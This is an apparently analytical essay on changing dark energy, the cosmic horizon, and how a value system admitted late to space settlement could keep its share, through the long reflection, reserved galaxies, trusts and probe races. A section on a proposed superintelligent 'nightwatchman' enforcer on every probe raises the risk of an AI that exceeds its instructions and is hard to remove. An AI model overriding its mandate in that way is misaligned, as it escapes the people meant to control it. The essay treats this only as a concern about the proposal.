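The 4.2σ figure relied on supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey, whose team later revised how it compares brightness measurements between telescopes. The revised catalogue lowers the preference for changing dark energy to 3.2σ, according to *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026), which also gives 3.2σ and 3.4σ for two other recently reanalysed catalogues. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) warns that an error of a few hundredths of a magnitude between near and distant supernovae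 can look like changing dark energy, and calls the present evidence a "dataset-dependent indication rather than a settled discovery".

In *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, Lahav and Shah (2026) set out the arguments for and against changing dark energy. (ΛCDM is the standard model, and Λ is its constant dark energy.) One argument for change is that the data still favour it when they swap any one dataset for an alternative. Another is that it removes a conflict over neutrino mass. If dark energy is constant, the cosmological data imply that the three kinds of neutrino have a combined mass below 0.048 electronvolts, but laboratory experiments imply at least 0.058.

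Some evidence favours constant dark energy. A fit that holds $w$ fixed gives about $-0.97 \pm 0.02$, and it would be an odd coincidence for changing dark energy to average out so close to $-1$. The fits with a changing $w$ also put it below $-1$ in the past, which the simplest physical theories don't allow. The evidence for change also depends on how much of the background radiation scattered off gas on its way to us. If somewhat more scattered than the Planck satellite's data suggest, constant dark energy would again be the better explanation. Defenders of the standard model still have to suppose that one of the three main datasets has an undiscovered bias and that the disagreement between the other two is a fluke.

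Lahav and Shah translate 3.2σ into odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of changing dark energy. Those odds seem reasonable for now, though some astronomers are more confident. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, that she is very convinced that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey don't quite fit the leading theory. DESI has now mapped 47 million galaxies and quasars, and Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* reports that the analysis of the full sample is expected in 2027.

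### Why the fits can't be run far into the future

It's tempting to take the best fit for changing dark energy and use it to recalculate the horizon. The usual formula is

$$w(a) = w_0 + w_a(1-a),$$

where $w_0$ is the value today and $w_a$ describes how it has changed. Among the fits that Lahav and Shah list, the one with the revised Dark Energy Survey supernovae has $w_0 \approx -0.80$ and $w_a \approx -0.72$.

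In the past, $a$ was between 0 and 1, so the formula keeps $w$ between $-1.52$ and $-0.80$. In the future, $a$ grows without limit, and so does $w$. The value of $w$ passes $-1/3$ when space has stretched by a factor of about 1.65 and reaches 0 at a factor of about 2.1. By the time space has stretched tenfold, the pressure of dark energy is 5.7 times its energy density. No known substance behaves like this. The formula is a straight line that describes the past reasonably well, but there's no reason for dark energy to follow it forever.

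If dark energy faded away, the horizon would disappear and light could eventually reach any galaxy. Using similar values, Lahav and Shah find that matter would again dominate the universe in about 6 billion years, after which the expansion would keep slowing.

But other formulas fit the same observations and lead somewhere else. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO*, tried five formulas with three supernova catalogues and found preferences for changing dark energy between 2.1σ and 3.7σ. One of the five, named after Barboza and Alcaniz, is

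$$w(a) = w_0 + w_a\,\frac{1-a}{1-2a+2a^2}.$$

With the same $w_0$ and $w_a$, this formula matches the straight line at the Big Bang and today. But as $a$ becomes very large, the fraction shrinks to zero and $w$ returns to $w_0$. If $w_0$ is about $-0.8$, the expansion keeps accelerating and the affectable universe still has an edge. So the straight line implies that no galaxy is ever lost, while this formula implies that nearly all of them eventually are. More data about the past won't necessarily settle this, because two formulas can agree closely for every $a$ below 1 and then diverge.

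A physical theory of dark energy would be a better guide. In the simplest candidates, called quintessence, a new field fills space and its energy changes over time. The field could settle at a constant density, which would produce a horizon much like Ord's, or it could fade away. Schilling also mentions the remote possibility of a Big Crunch, in which the expansion reverses and the universe collapses. Light could then travel only a limited distance before the collapse.

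We can roughly bound the loss from a short delay without knowing which theory of dark energy is right. Under any of them, the fraction of reachable galaxies lost each year is 3 divided by the distance, in light years, that light can still cover on the comoving map. For a 1,000-year wait to lose even 0.1% of the reachable galaxies, that distance would have to be about 3 million light years. The universe would have to end within a few million years or start expanding thousands of times faster than it does today, and none of the fits points to either.

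## The long reflection, in which everyone waits

Under the best-known proposal for delaying the settlement of space, everyone would wait. The philosophers William MacAskill and Ord have argued that humanity should work out what is valuable before it spreads to the stars. They call this period the long reflection.

Ord's plan for humanity, which *What is existential security* quotes from his book *The Precipice*, starts with existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. The long reflection follows, and humanity sets about achieving its potential only afterwards. According to *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, people who favour the long reflection want no substantial settlement of space until it is over, and they accept that humanity might then choose never to leave Earth.

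*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects several descriptions of such a period. In a 2018 interview, MacAskill imagined perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, with far better technology than ours and almost no risk of extinction. He compared this to a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. (If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, 10,000 years is more like seven hours of an 80-year life.) Ord's picture is less drastic. He thinks life and progress in most areas would continue, and suggests the Renaissance as a comparison. People could act before answering every question, but they would need to be confident about the broad shape of their aims before taking each irreversible step.

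### What the proposed durations would lose

Estimates of how long the long reflection should take differ by a factor of thousands. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes several. Ord suggests "centuries (or more)", Greaves and colleagues at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute suggest perhaps tens of thousands of years, and the writer Wei Dai suggests thousands or millions. MacAskill said 10,000 years in one interview and perhaps a million in another the same year.

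The table assigns each proposal a specific number of years and applies the yearly horizon loss of one part in 5.5 billion, or just over 3 galaxies.

| Proposal | Years used here | Fraction lost to the horizon | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, centuries or more | 300 | 1 in 18 million | 950 |
| MacAskill, first interview | 10,000 | 1 in 550,000 | 32,000 |
| Greaves and colleagues, tens of thousands | 50,000 | 1 in 110,000 | 160,000 |
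| MacAskill, second interview | 1 million | 1 in 5,500 | 3.2 million |
| Dai, upper end | 5 million | 1 in 1,100 | 16 million |

Waiting also wastes starlight. On the cautious assumption that the stars' resources last a billion years, a million-year wait loses 0.1% of them, several times the loss to the horizon. The two losses total about 0.12%. On linear values, a million years of thought would therefore be worthwhile if it led people to use the galaxies a little over 0.12% better.

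A participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion Stefan Schubert started in 2021, applies Bostrom's argument for safety over speed to the long reflection. The participant argues that spreading today's values could itself ruin most of the future.

These figures leave out the chance that humanity goes extinct during the reflection. Suppose that staying in the Solar System adds one in a million to the yearly risk of extinction. Over 10,000 years that adds up to about 1%, or 5,500 times the loss to the horizon. The added risk would have to be below one in 5.5 billion a year to be no worse than the horizon. Another participant in the discussion worries that waiting could increase the danger if most threats are local, because everyone would still be in one place. So the reflection risks little only if humanity has already become extremely safe, which is MacAskill and Ord's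 condition for starting it.

### Why this kind of delay favours an excluded group

A wait that applies to everyone is about the best kind of delay for a value system that others want to keep out. The totalists in the running example lose no larger a fraction than their opponents, and the remaining galaxies are still empty when the wait ends. The totalists could then receive a full tenth of them without anyone having to give up galaxies they had already taken.

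Totalists can also argue their case during the long reflection. MacAskill doesn't want the participants to commit to any one moral method, and he hopes they will find an aim that many value systems can endorse. If they can't, he suggests a compromise in which part of civilisation pursues art and flourishing while other parts pursue pure bliss. He has also considered dividing the universe equally among 10 billion people and letting them trade. He guessed this might give them a thousand galaxies each, although Ord's count of 17.5 billion affectable galaxies gives them fewer than two. If a tenth of those people were totalists, they would get a tenth of the universe without needing anyone else to approve of their values.

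However, the proposal doesn't guarantee totalists a share. MacAskill hesitates over the equal division because there may be a correct moral view that many people would miss. If the reflection converged on the view that barely happy lives are bad, totalists might get nothing, even after a fair hearing.

The case is also favourable partly because it assumes such a reasonable world. Lukas Gloor, quoted by MichaelA, points out that if careful altruists who are willing to change their minds control the future, they will already have averted most of the bad outcomes. Gloor is writing about preventing suffering, but the point applies here too. An unpopular minority would most need a fair 10,000-year debate in a world that couldn't organise one, because people who could would probably treat the minority decently anyway.

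### Who would enforce the wait

Hanson, an economist, objects to the wait on political grounds. He argues that many people's small choices tend to push in the same direction, and that within a few decades they add up to changes a society could reverse only at enormous cost. The spread of cars is a plausible example. Nobody voted to rebuild cities around them, but undoing that now would be extremely expensive.

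To prevent every practically irreversible change for centuries, governments would have to control much of ordinary life, not just the limited number of dangerous activities that could lead to a nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson thinks coordination on this scale could fairly be called "world government". Such a government would also have to suppress a lot of competition between firms, cultures and states, because that competition causes many of the changes.

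Less competition might make the thinking worse. A comment on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* suggests that hardly anyone may know how to deliberate well without competitive pressure. In the commenter's view, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered. A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* worries that a long chain of reasoning will probably contain a serious mistake unless people keep testing it against the world, and would rather reflect while expanding. If either commenter is right, waiting longer may not produce a better plan, in which case even a tiny loss of galaxies would bring no benefit.

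Hanson also fears that the wait would never end. People would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the wait required a strong consensus, any small group could prolong it. Counting only losses to the cosmic horizon, a 1% chance of an endless wait is about as bad for the totalists as a guaranteed wait of 50 million years.

### Rules that fix values by accident

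Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could become safe enough to start the reflection without first making the decisions it is for. Ending the risk of nuclear war, for example, might take a global government or a single power with a monopoly on the weapons, and whether to accept either is the kind of question people are meant to consider during the reflection. Longer lifespans raise the same problem, because Stocker suspects that people would only put up with a 10,000-year wait if most of them could expect to see the end of it. Otherwise 500 generations would have to make sacrifices for people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids.

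A society organised around waiting might also judge these questions in its own favour. Aristotle defended slavery while living in a society that relied on it, and Stocker asks whether the philosophers of the long reflection would defend their own society just as blindly. This is a particular danger for totalists. If people begin the wait convinced that totalism is abhorrent and build their institutions accordingly, 10,000 years of discussion might only entrench that conviction.

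The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* describes a more general version of the criticism. Measures that reduce existential risk often restrict later moral choices, so it may not make sense to treat safety and reflection as separate stages.

Ord wants humanity to lock in as little as possible, but he accepts that a commitment to avoid extinction is itself a form of lock-in. He suggests treating this commitment like a constitution, which people can change only with difficulty, and requiring a large supermajority for the most drastic choices. He also told Fitch, who interviewed him about the book, that institutions which must never fail might overreach and diminish humanity's potential without anyone noticing.

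A supermajority rule could help or hurt the excluded group. It would stop a bare majority from settling the universe without them. But Hanson worries about this kind of rule, because a minority that hated totalism could use it to block any settlement that included totalists.

### How much the defenders would forbid

Some defenders have a much looser rule in mind than the one Hanson attacks. One participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* would allow many changes that are extremely hard to reverse and forbid only those that are irreversible even in principle. Another replies that reversibility is a matter of degree, because with enough effort and coordination people could undo almost anything short of extinction.

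Launching probes into space seems like one of the clearest irreversible acts. If a probe leaves at 99% of light speed, a later probe with the same engine can't catch it before it arrives, and by the time the later one gets there, the first may have started copying itself. Banning only launches would keep the galaxies available to divide later and leave people free to change their cities, laws and customs. Hanson himself allows that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

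But even a narrow ban would be hard to enforce for centuries. With replicators as light as Armstrong and Sandberg's, a single small launch could break it. The authorities would have to watch everyone capable of building a replicator. Anyone who expected others to cheat would also have a reason to leave first.

Other participants think that people could live with a static world more easily than Hanson supposes. Technology barely changed for tens of thousands of years of prehistory, and many political movements today want less change. If they are right, a long wait seems more achievable, but people would also be more likely never to end it.

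The participants also disagree about whether the alternatives are worse. One would prefer even an endless reflection to a future in which AI destroys humanity, or in which economic pressure on emulated minds (software copies of human brains) wears away human values. Another, apparently Hanson, replies that the competitive world of emulations in his book *The Age of Em* contains a great deal that he values, and that he would prefer it to an eternal reflection.

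Timing is also a problem. On Ord's plan the reflection starts only once humanity is safe, so humanity would already have had to survive the dangers from AI. Avoiding those dangers therefore can't be counted as a benefit of the reflection.

### Whether the wait could be much shorter

A shorter wait would reduce the political problems. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that once AI can automate intellectual work, AI-assisted reflection might achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000. Stocker considers an extreme version of this idea. All the thinking that humans have ever done amounts to roughly $10^{36}$ operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform $10^{42}$ per second, so it could match that total in a millionth of a second. If moral philosophy needs only computation, the whole reflection might take a few days.

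A ten-year reflection would lose about 32 galaxies to the horizon, compared with 32,000 for a 10,000-year one. On linear values, this difference of one part in 550,000 hardly matters. The main advantage of the shorter reflection is that an agreement would only have to last a decade. Most of the people who made it would live to see it end, and they would have less time to grow attached to the arrangement.

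Stocker isn't persuaded, because somebody would first have to build the computer, and humanity could commit itself to a terrible future in the meantime. He also doubts that there is a single answer to find. Drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he points out that classical and Christian ideals are still irreconcilable after two thousand years, even though both contain values that seem obviously good. If he's right, the totalists and their opponents would disagree about as much as before even with more computing power, and they would still have to bargain.

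The length of the wait also depends on how much people let AI systems decide. In the interviews that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill calls it reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would rather have them supply arguments while people make the judgements, or have people hand over the judgements gradually, perhaps over a very long time. But people probably couldn't absorb 1,000 years' worth of moral argument in a few years without taking much of it on trust. A very short reflection may therefore need something close to the handover he warned against.

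MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) broadens the proposal to an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, with the long reflection as one possible form. His provisional list of what such a society needs includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible and having enough stability that nobody can easily overturn its arrangements. Somebody would therefore still need the power to protect those arrangements.

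The totalists could therefore accept all of Ord's figures and still refuse to wait. A 10,000-year reflection would reduce their share very little, but they would have to trust whoever enforced it to hear them fairly and to give up power at the end. Hanson and the defenders disagree about how far anyone should trust such an enforcer, and better estimates of the number of reachable galaxies won't settle that.

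## When a share is reserved for a value system not yet admitted

The other parties might refuse to wait. They could settle the universe now and set aside the totalists' tenth as a reserved share until year 1,000, when they reconsider. They could leave the galaxies in that share empty, or settle them in trust and hand them over if they receive instructions from home. Ord supplies the distances needed to compare these options, but he doesn't calculate how much a reserved share would lose. The figures below for that loss are new calculations based on his numbers.

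### Leaving the galaxies empty

If the galaxies stay empty, the totalists set out 1,000 years late, and their loss depends on where their tenth lies. It could be a cone with its point at the Milky Way, covering a tenth of the sky. The galaxies in that cone would be spread evenly from near to far, so the totalists would lose the usual one part in 5.5 billion of their share for each year of delay.

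The others might prefer to reserve the most distant galaxies, which they would be the last to reach themselves. The outermost 1% of the affectable universe is a shell with a thickness of

$$\left(1-0.99^{1/3}\right)\times 16.5\text{ billion} \approx 55\text{ million light years},$$

about the distance from here to the Virgo cluster. The shell loses one light year of thickness a year, or one part in 55 million. That is a hundred times the cone's rate, and the shell is gone after about 55 million years. Even so, a 1,000-year wait would take only one part in 55,000 of their share.

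The Local Group loses no galaxies to the horizon, but it has only 55, and the totalists were expecting nearly 2 billion. If they accepted the whole Local Group instead of their tenth, they would get about 3 parts in 100 million of what they were promised. On linear values, that is far worse than waiting for the cone. A promise of "a tenth of the universe" is therefore worth little unless it specifies which tenth.

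Empty galaxies also need protection. The cone would border other people's territory for 16 billion light years, and anyone in a neighbouring galaxy could send a probe across. Such a probe might arrive millions of years before the totalists.

### Settling them in trust

Under a trust, the others send probes to the totalists' galaxies at the same time as they send them to all the rest. The probes carry instructions to hold those galaxies until a message from home arrives with the decision.

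The totalists wouldn't have to travel after the probes if their minds could be rebuilt from records carried on board. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, notes that people often put the information in a human brain at hundreds of terabytes, and that a gram of DNA can already store hundreds of petabytes. Each gram of DNA on board could therefore hold the records of about a thousand totalists, and the message would only need to contain an instruction on whether to rebuild them.

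The message moves at the speed of light and the probe moves slightly slower. If the probe travels at a fraction $f$ of light speed and the message leaves $T$ years later, the message catches up after $d$ light years, where

$$\frac{d}{f} = d + T, \quad\text{so}\quad d = \frac{f}{1-f}\,T.$$

If probes travel at 99% of light speed, a message sent $T$ years after launch overtakes them at a distance $d$ of $99T$ light years. For a delay of 1,000 years, that is 99,000 light years, roughly the width of the Milky Way. The decision therefore reaches every other galaxy before settlers do, except perhaps a dwarf galaxy or two beside the Milky Way. The totalists lose no galaxies to the horizon, and no starlight beyond what everyone loses while probes are in flight, except inside the Milky Way, where settlers might hold a star for up to 1,000 years before the decision arrives.

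The decision could take much longer than that and still reach the probes. A probe that maintains 99% of light speed can go 99% as far as light, so its farthest targets are 165 million light years inside the edge of the affectable universe. A message's reach shrinks by one light year for each year it is delayed, so the senders have about 165 million years before the farthest probes can no longer be contacted. Slower probes allow more time, and at 80% of light speed the final deadline is about 3.7 billion years away. A message sent 1,000 years after the launch of such a probe overtakes it at 4,000 light years.

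These deadlines assume that the probes can detect the message. Ord mentions that today's television broadcasts will eventually approach the edge of the affectable universe, but they may be too thinly spread and too stretched in wavelength to detect. A real trust would need a very powerful transmitter, and some probes might still miss the message.

The parties would therefore have to agree before launch on what a probe does if it receives no message, because nobody can change its instructions once it is out of reach. If the probe is instructed to hold the galaxy until told otherwise and no message arrives, the others keep the galaxy for good. If it is instructed to hand the galaxy over after some date unless told not to, the totalists get it, even if everyone at home has concluded that totalist values are as bad as they seemed.

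### How much of the trust anyone could check

A trust works only if whoever holds the galaxies obeys the message. Olson calculates how far away a settlement can be and still report home. He treats the total comoving distance that light can yet cover, which he puts at 16.6 billion light years, as a budget. Sending a probe at speed $v$ (as a fraction of light speed) to a distance $R$ uses up $R/v$ of the budget, because that's how far light would have gone in the same time. Each message between the settlement and home uses up another $R$. If $n$ messages are possible, then

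$$\frac{R}{v} + nR = R_{max}.$$

For a single report, $n$ is 1. If the probe travels at nearly the speed of light, $R$ is a little over 8 billion light years, half of $R_{max}$. A sphere of that radius has an eighth of the volume of the affectable universe and, by Ord's estimate, contains about 2 billion galaxies. No report of compliance can ever return from the other seven eighths.

Slower expansion has limited benefit because the settlers also reach less. At 26% of light speed, messages from half of everything they settle still cannot reach home. Olson compares settling such a region to settling the inside of a black hole.

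The table combines Olson's results with the deadlines for a message chasing a probe that travels at 99% of light speed. Messages go back and forth, so 70 messages make 35 exchanges.

| Destination | Distance (light years) | Latest message that arrives before the probe | Messages possible after arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andromeda, in the Local Group | 2.5 million | after 25,000 years | no limit |
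| NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside it | 6 million | after 61,000 years | 2,770 |
| IC 342 group | 11 million | after 110,000 years | 1,510 |
| Perseus–Pisces supercluster | 230 million | after 2.3 million years | 70 |
| Halfway to the edge | 8.2 billion | after 83 million years | 1 |
| The probe's farthest targets | 16.3 billion | after 165 million years | none |

Leaving the galaxies empty doesn't avoid this problem. Nobody at home would ever see whether squatters travelling at the same speeds had reached the farther seven eighths of the cone, so the totalists would find out only when they got there.

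Responding to a broken promise is also harder than learning about it. Somebody has to reach the galaxy, the report has to come back, and then a second ship has to make the journey. For ships close to light speed, this triples the distance that the budget must cover, so enforcement from home is possible only within a third of the affectable radius, or one twenty-seventh of the volume.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that the inhabitants of nearby galaxies might need millions of years to learn of a conquest and prepare a response, and would probably rather strengthen their own defences than fight a distant war. It concludes that no system based on punishing offenders could work between galaxies.

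The totalists could try to avoid some of these difficulties by asking for the nearest tenth of the affectable universe. It extends 7.7 billion light years, so all of it lies within the region that can report home, and none of it will cross the horizon for billions of years. But this would give them four fifths of all the galaxies from which Earth can ever get an answer, and the others may well refuse. The totalists would also have to wait more than 45 billion years for a report from the outer edge.

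A report can also be false. In an example from Forethought, Earl on Earth agrees to spend some of his resources on hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, if Andy in the Andromeda galaxy runs copies of Earl. From space, a computer running hedonium plausibly looks much like one running copies of Earl. Even if news that Andy is cheating gets out, Earl will have kept his side of the bargain for 2 million years by the time it reaches him. The totalists would have the same difficulty confirming that a distant computer was running their barely happy minds.

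Whether they need confirmation depends on what they want. Olson compares unseen settlements to distant descendants, whom people care about with no hope of meeting them. Totalists who want happy minds to exist lose nothing if they never hear about them, so long as the trustees comply. But a party that wants resources only for use at home can't benefit from a galaxy beyond the halfway mark, because nothing can come back. Such a party could give up its claim to the farther seven eighths of the galaxies without losing anything, which might make those galaxies the easiest for the totalists to get.

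### Whether the settlers would still obey

Ord thinks a civilisation that lasts for billions of years has to face the possibility that its values will drift until its aims are very different from the original ones. He finds it unclear whether this would generally be good or bad. Drift is mostly bad for a trust. Some settlers might come to like totalism more than their ancestors did, but handing over a galaxy to strangers is a very specific act, and most changes in values would make it less likely.

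Drift needn't slow the expansion. Olson argues that expansion continues as long as the people in each newly settled galaxy have any reason of their own to settle the next. Settlers could therefore keep expanding to the edge of the affectable universe long after they had forgotten why a tenth of it was reserved for another value system.

To see how quickly a promise could disappear, suppose that settlers advance in hops of 5 million light years, and that at each hop there is a 0.1% chance that they fail to pass the promise on. It takes 1,000 hops to get 5 billion light years out. The promise survives all of them with probability

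$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

If the chance of failure is 0.01% per hop, the promise survives about 90% of the time. Both rates are invented, but even at the lower one, the totalists would lose a tenth of their galaxies at that distance, far more than the one part in 5.5 million they would lose by leaving late.

Probes that fly directly from home to each galaxy, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's design, avoid the chain. If the decision comes after 1,000 years, it reaches nearly all of them in flight, before anyone has grown up at the destination. The trustee is then a machine with an instruction, and the totalists could inspect it before launch. They would not have to worry about millions of years of politics, but they would still have to worry about hidden instructions and damage on the way.

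This advantage fades if the decision takes longer. After a million years, the message overtakes a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light at a distance of 99 million light years. At Ord's average density, a sphere of that radius holds nearly 4,000 galaxies, and people might have lived in some of them for most of the million years. The trustees would have to give up their homes, and they would be in a strong position to bargain. In its essay on compromise, Forethought worries that one party might extort another by threatening to create something that the other finds terrible. Trustees could demand half of a galaxy in exchange for leaving, or threaten to fill it with suffering minds if the totalists insisted on taking all of it.

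Once the totalists have their galaxies, the expansion of space starts to protect them. After about 150 billion years, each cluster or group of galaxies is cut off from the others. Ord observes that a disaster in one region could then no longer spread to the rest. But galaxies in the same cluster stay within reach of one another forever, so the totalists would be safer with whole clusters than with a tenth of the galaxies in each.

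### An enforcer on every probe

Since nobody can punish distant trustees, Forethought proposes sending an enforcer with them. The proposal develops a suggestion from the space governance supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the project calls a recommendation rather than a prediction. Every probe leaving the Solar System would carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, powerful enough to overrule anyone in the settlement the probe founds. It would enforce a short universal code: respect property, don't destroy the universe and don't create astronomical suffering. It would also stop new probes from leaving unless they carried a copy of it, so the code would spread with the settlers.

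A nightwatchman could hold a reserved share. Forethought wants nightwatchmen to enforce contracts between people in different star systems and to accept policy changes from legitimate authorities. Admitting the totalists could be one of those changes. If the system worked, neither drift among the settlers nor the lack of reports would matter much.

The totalists would still have reasons for concern:

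- **The code itself.** Its authors would have to define astronomical suffering. If people who regard barely happy lives as bad wrote the definition, it could forbid exactly what the totalists want to do with their galaxies.
- **Control of the updates.** A channel that can deliver the totalists' share can also cancel it. Forethought gives a vote by everyone as an example of a legitimate update, but settlers in the farther seven eighths could never get their votes back to Earth. In practice, a minority near home would decide for the rest.
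- **Shared bugs.** If every nightwatchman had the same flaw, every settlement would have it. Different designs would reduce that danger, but each extra design makes it more likely that at least one of them fails.

Forethought acknowledges that the code would be a form of lock-in, and suggests delaying the launch of probes until people have thought carefully about it. The proposal also depends on proof that a nightwatchman will enforce the narrow code and nothing else. If such proof turns out to be impossible, Forethought says it would probably oppose the idea. It seems right for the totalists to insist on the same condition, because an enforcer that exceeds its instructions would be even harder to remove than disobedient settlers.

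### Published plans for dividing space

Some published plans would leave part of the universe unallocated for people to divide later. According to the forum post *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, *AI 2040*'s supplement suggests handing out resources a tenth at a time, with the first tenth going out immediately, the second after 100 years, the third after 1,000 years and the rest later still. The post criticises the *AI 2040* scenario for letting present wealth turn into permanent ownership of galaxies.

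This would suit a value system that gains admission in year 1,000. Its holders would have missed two instalments out of ten, so they could still get a tenth of everything by receiving an eighth of what was left. But if each instalment comes ten times later than the one before, the ninth comes after a billion years and the tenth after 10 billion. If the galaxies were left empty until then, about 20% of the ninth and 80% of the tenth would be lost beyond the horizon, or roughly a tenth of all resources. Nearly all of that loss would be avoided if the final instalments came within 100 million years.

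The post's author would rather divide space by distance. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now, and hold a competition or civic process later for each further shell of 1,000 light years. If settlers expand at 99% of light speed and decisions are made on Earth, the message assigning each shell must leave about ten years after the previous one, or settlers will reach stars that nobody has assigned. This would require a new round every ten years for 165 million years, unless people decided many shells at once. But it would let them correct the mistakes of earlier rounds, and nobody would have to stop expanding.

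A commenter on the post objects that people could win later rounds by cloning themselves. The author suggests counting all the clones of one person as a single claimant. This matters especially for the totalists, who aim to create enormous numbers of minds. If shares depended on a later headcount, the others would have good reason to fear admitting them. A tenth fixed at the start gives nobody a reason to multiply.

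The author also proposes making shares inalienable, so that nobody can sell, pledge or lease them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, ordinary Russians received shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to the people who went on to control the economy. An excluded group might make the same mistake if its members doubted that anyone would ever admit them. But a complete ban would block useful exchanges. Forethought expects that groups will value different places, and a group with a distant shell might swap it for fewer galaxies closer to home.

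All these plans require someone who can stop the strongest party from ignoring them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could grab the unowned resources of the Solar System. It could then launch its own probes to the totalists' galaxies. Existing law offers little protection. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from appropriating territory in space but has no procedure for holding galaxies in trust.

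*On owning galaxies* attributes the belief that property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence to a "huge lack of imagination". If that's right, a reserved share is worth no more than any other property claim made before the transition. *Carving up the future* is more hopeful about written agreements. It recommends drafting documents now that later negotiators could borrow from if they are short of time, or settle on because everyone already knows them. Such a draft could specify which galaxies the excluded group would get and what a probe should do if no message arrives, though it couldn't bind anyone.

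## When others settle first and nothing is reserved

Suppose the others start settling the universe today, reserve nothing for the totalists, and let them send ships wherever they like from year 1,000. By then the horizon has put only one galaxy in 5.5 million out of the totalists' reach, but their loss is greater than that because the others' ships are already heading for the rest.

### One year behind for good

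If everyone's probes have the same top speed, probes that leave a year late stay a year behind. They land second at every galaxy the others have aimed for. If the first to land keeps the galaxy, and the others have aimed for all of them, the totalists lose their whole share after a delay of one year, just as they would after 1,000 years.

To get anywhere first, the totalists need faster probes. Say the early probes travel at a fraction $v_1$ of light speed, and the totalists' probes leave $T$ years later at $v_2$. Both arrive together at a distance of $d$ light years when

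$$\frac{d}{v_1} = T + \frac{d}{v_2}, \quad\text{so}\quad d = \frac{T}{1/v_1 - 1/v_2}.$$

With speeds of 95% and 99% and a delay of 1,000 years, $d$ is about 23,500 light years, which is less than the distance to the centre of the Milky Way. The others keep what they have settled in our part of the galaxy, and the totalists are first to nearly everything beyond it. (This ignores the expansion of space, but the formula still works with comoving distances if the ships keep up their speed.)

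The table keeps the 1,000-year delay and the totalists' speed of 99%, and varies the speed of the early probes.

| Speed of the early probes | Distance at which the totalists overtake (light years) |
|---|---|
| 95% of light speed | 23,500 |
| 98% | 97,000 |
| 98.9% | 980,000 |
| 98.99% | 9.8 million |
| 98.9999% | 980 million |
| 99% | never |

In the second-to-last row, the totalists' speed advantage is just 300 metres per second, yet they lose the race for only about 0.02% of the galaxies within reach. With no speed advantage, they lose the race for all of those galaxies.

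In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) derives the same overtaking condition but expects engines to stop improving eventually. Faster probes need more fuel to brake and suffer worse collisions with dust, so everyone's probes may end up with roughly the same top speed. If the others can already reach that speed when they launch, the totalists can't overtake them.

### Galaxies or stars

Whether totalists lose their whole share also depends on what the first arrival gets to keep. A galaxy like the Milky Way is 100,000 light years across. If the others send it a single probe, its descendants need tens of thousands of years to reach the far side. Totalists who land on that side 1,000 years late would still reach the stars around them first, and could end up with almost half the galaxy.

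The others could prevent this by landing enough probes in each galaxy that every star is within 1,000 light years of one. A disc the size of the Milky Way would need about 2,500 landing sites. Armstrong and Sandberg allow six hours of the Sun's output for a fusion-powered launch with two probes per galaxy, so sending 2,500 per galaxy would take about ten months of output. Rivals determined to shut the totalists out could therefore do so with relatively little energy, but those who only wanted to expand might leave large gaps.

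### How soon it could be over

In Armstrong and Sandberg's worst case for light replicators, the probes would need six hours of the Sun's output. Their fission probes would need half an hour of it, and their antimatter probes a little over two hours. They suggest that aiming at clusters and spreading out from there could cut the energy by another factor of a hundred or a thousand.

A group could start with a square kilometre of solar panels and have probes on the way to every reachable galaxy about three decades later. Most of that time would go into taking Mercury apart to build solar collectors. If the totalists were excluded for 40 years, they would miss all of those galaxies. By the same estimate, sending probes to their own tenth of the galaxies would have used about 36 minutes of the Sun's output.

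Two complications could stretch this period:

- **Dust.** Armstrong and Sandberg think the Milky Way may be too dusty for a direct launch from the Sun. The probes might have to start from staging points a few thousand parsecs away, which is around 10,000 light years. Totalists admitted in year 1,000 would then have about 9,000 years to negotiate before the first probe left for another galaxy.
- **Heavy replicators.** If each replicator weighed 500 tonnes, the 11,400 years of fusion launches would be less than a tenth finished in year 1,000.

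Neither complication helps unless the others are willing to share. They would still control the staging points and the collectors.

### The richer group wins

With a 1,000-year head start, the others could also hold every useful star within almost 1,000 light years. That is millions of stars, while the totalists would at best have a share of one.

Sandberg considers two groups that leave from the same place at the same time. Each turns a fraction $f$ of its mass into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. The speed it can reach is

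$$v = c\sqrt{1-f^2}.$$

A group that puts half its mass into probes reaches 87% of light speed. A group with twice the resources can build the same number of probes from a quarter of its mass, and those reach 97%. By the overtaking formula, the richer group could leave 120 million years later and still be first to a galaxy a billion light years away. (The real advantage is smaller, because the faster probes have to carry more fuel to brake.)

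The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to a handful of good targets, but if the richer group finds out, it can do the same and win there too. Sandberg points out that this makes secrecy and a random choice of targets valuable. It might also push the poorer group towards probes that will probably fail but might arrive first. He notes that a group which expects to lose an open race has a reason to launch early and in secret.

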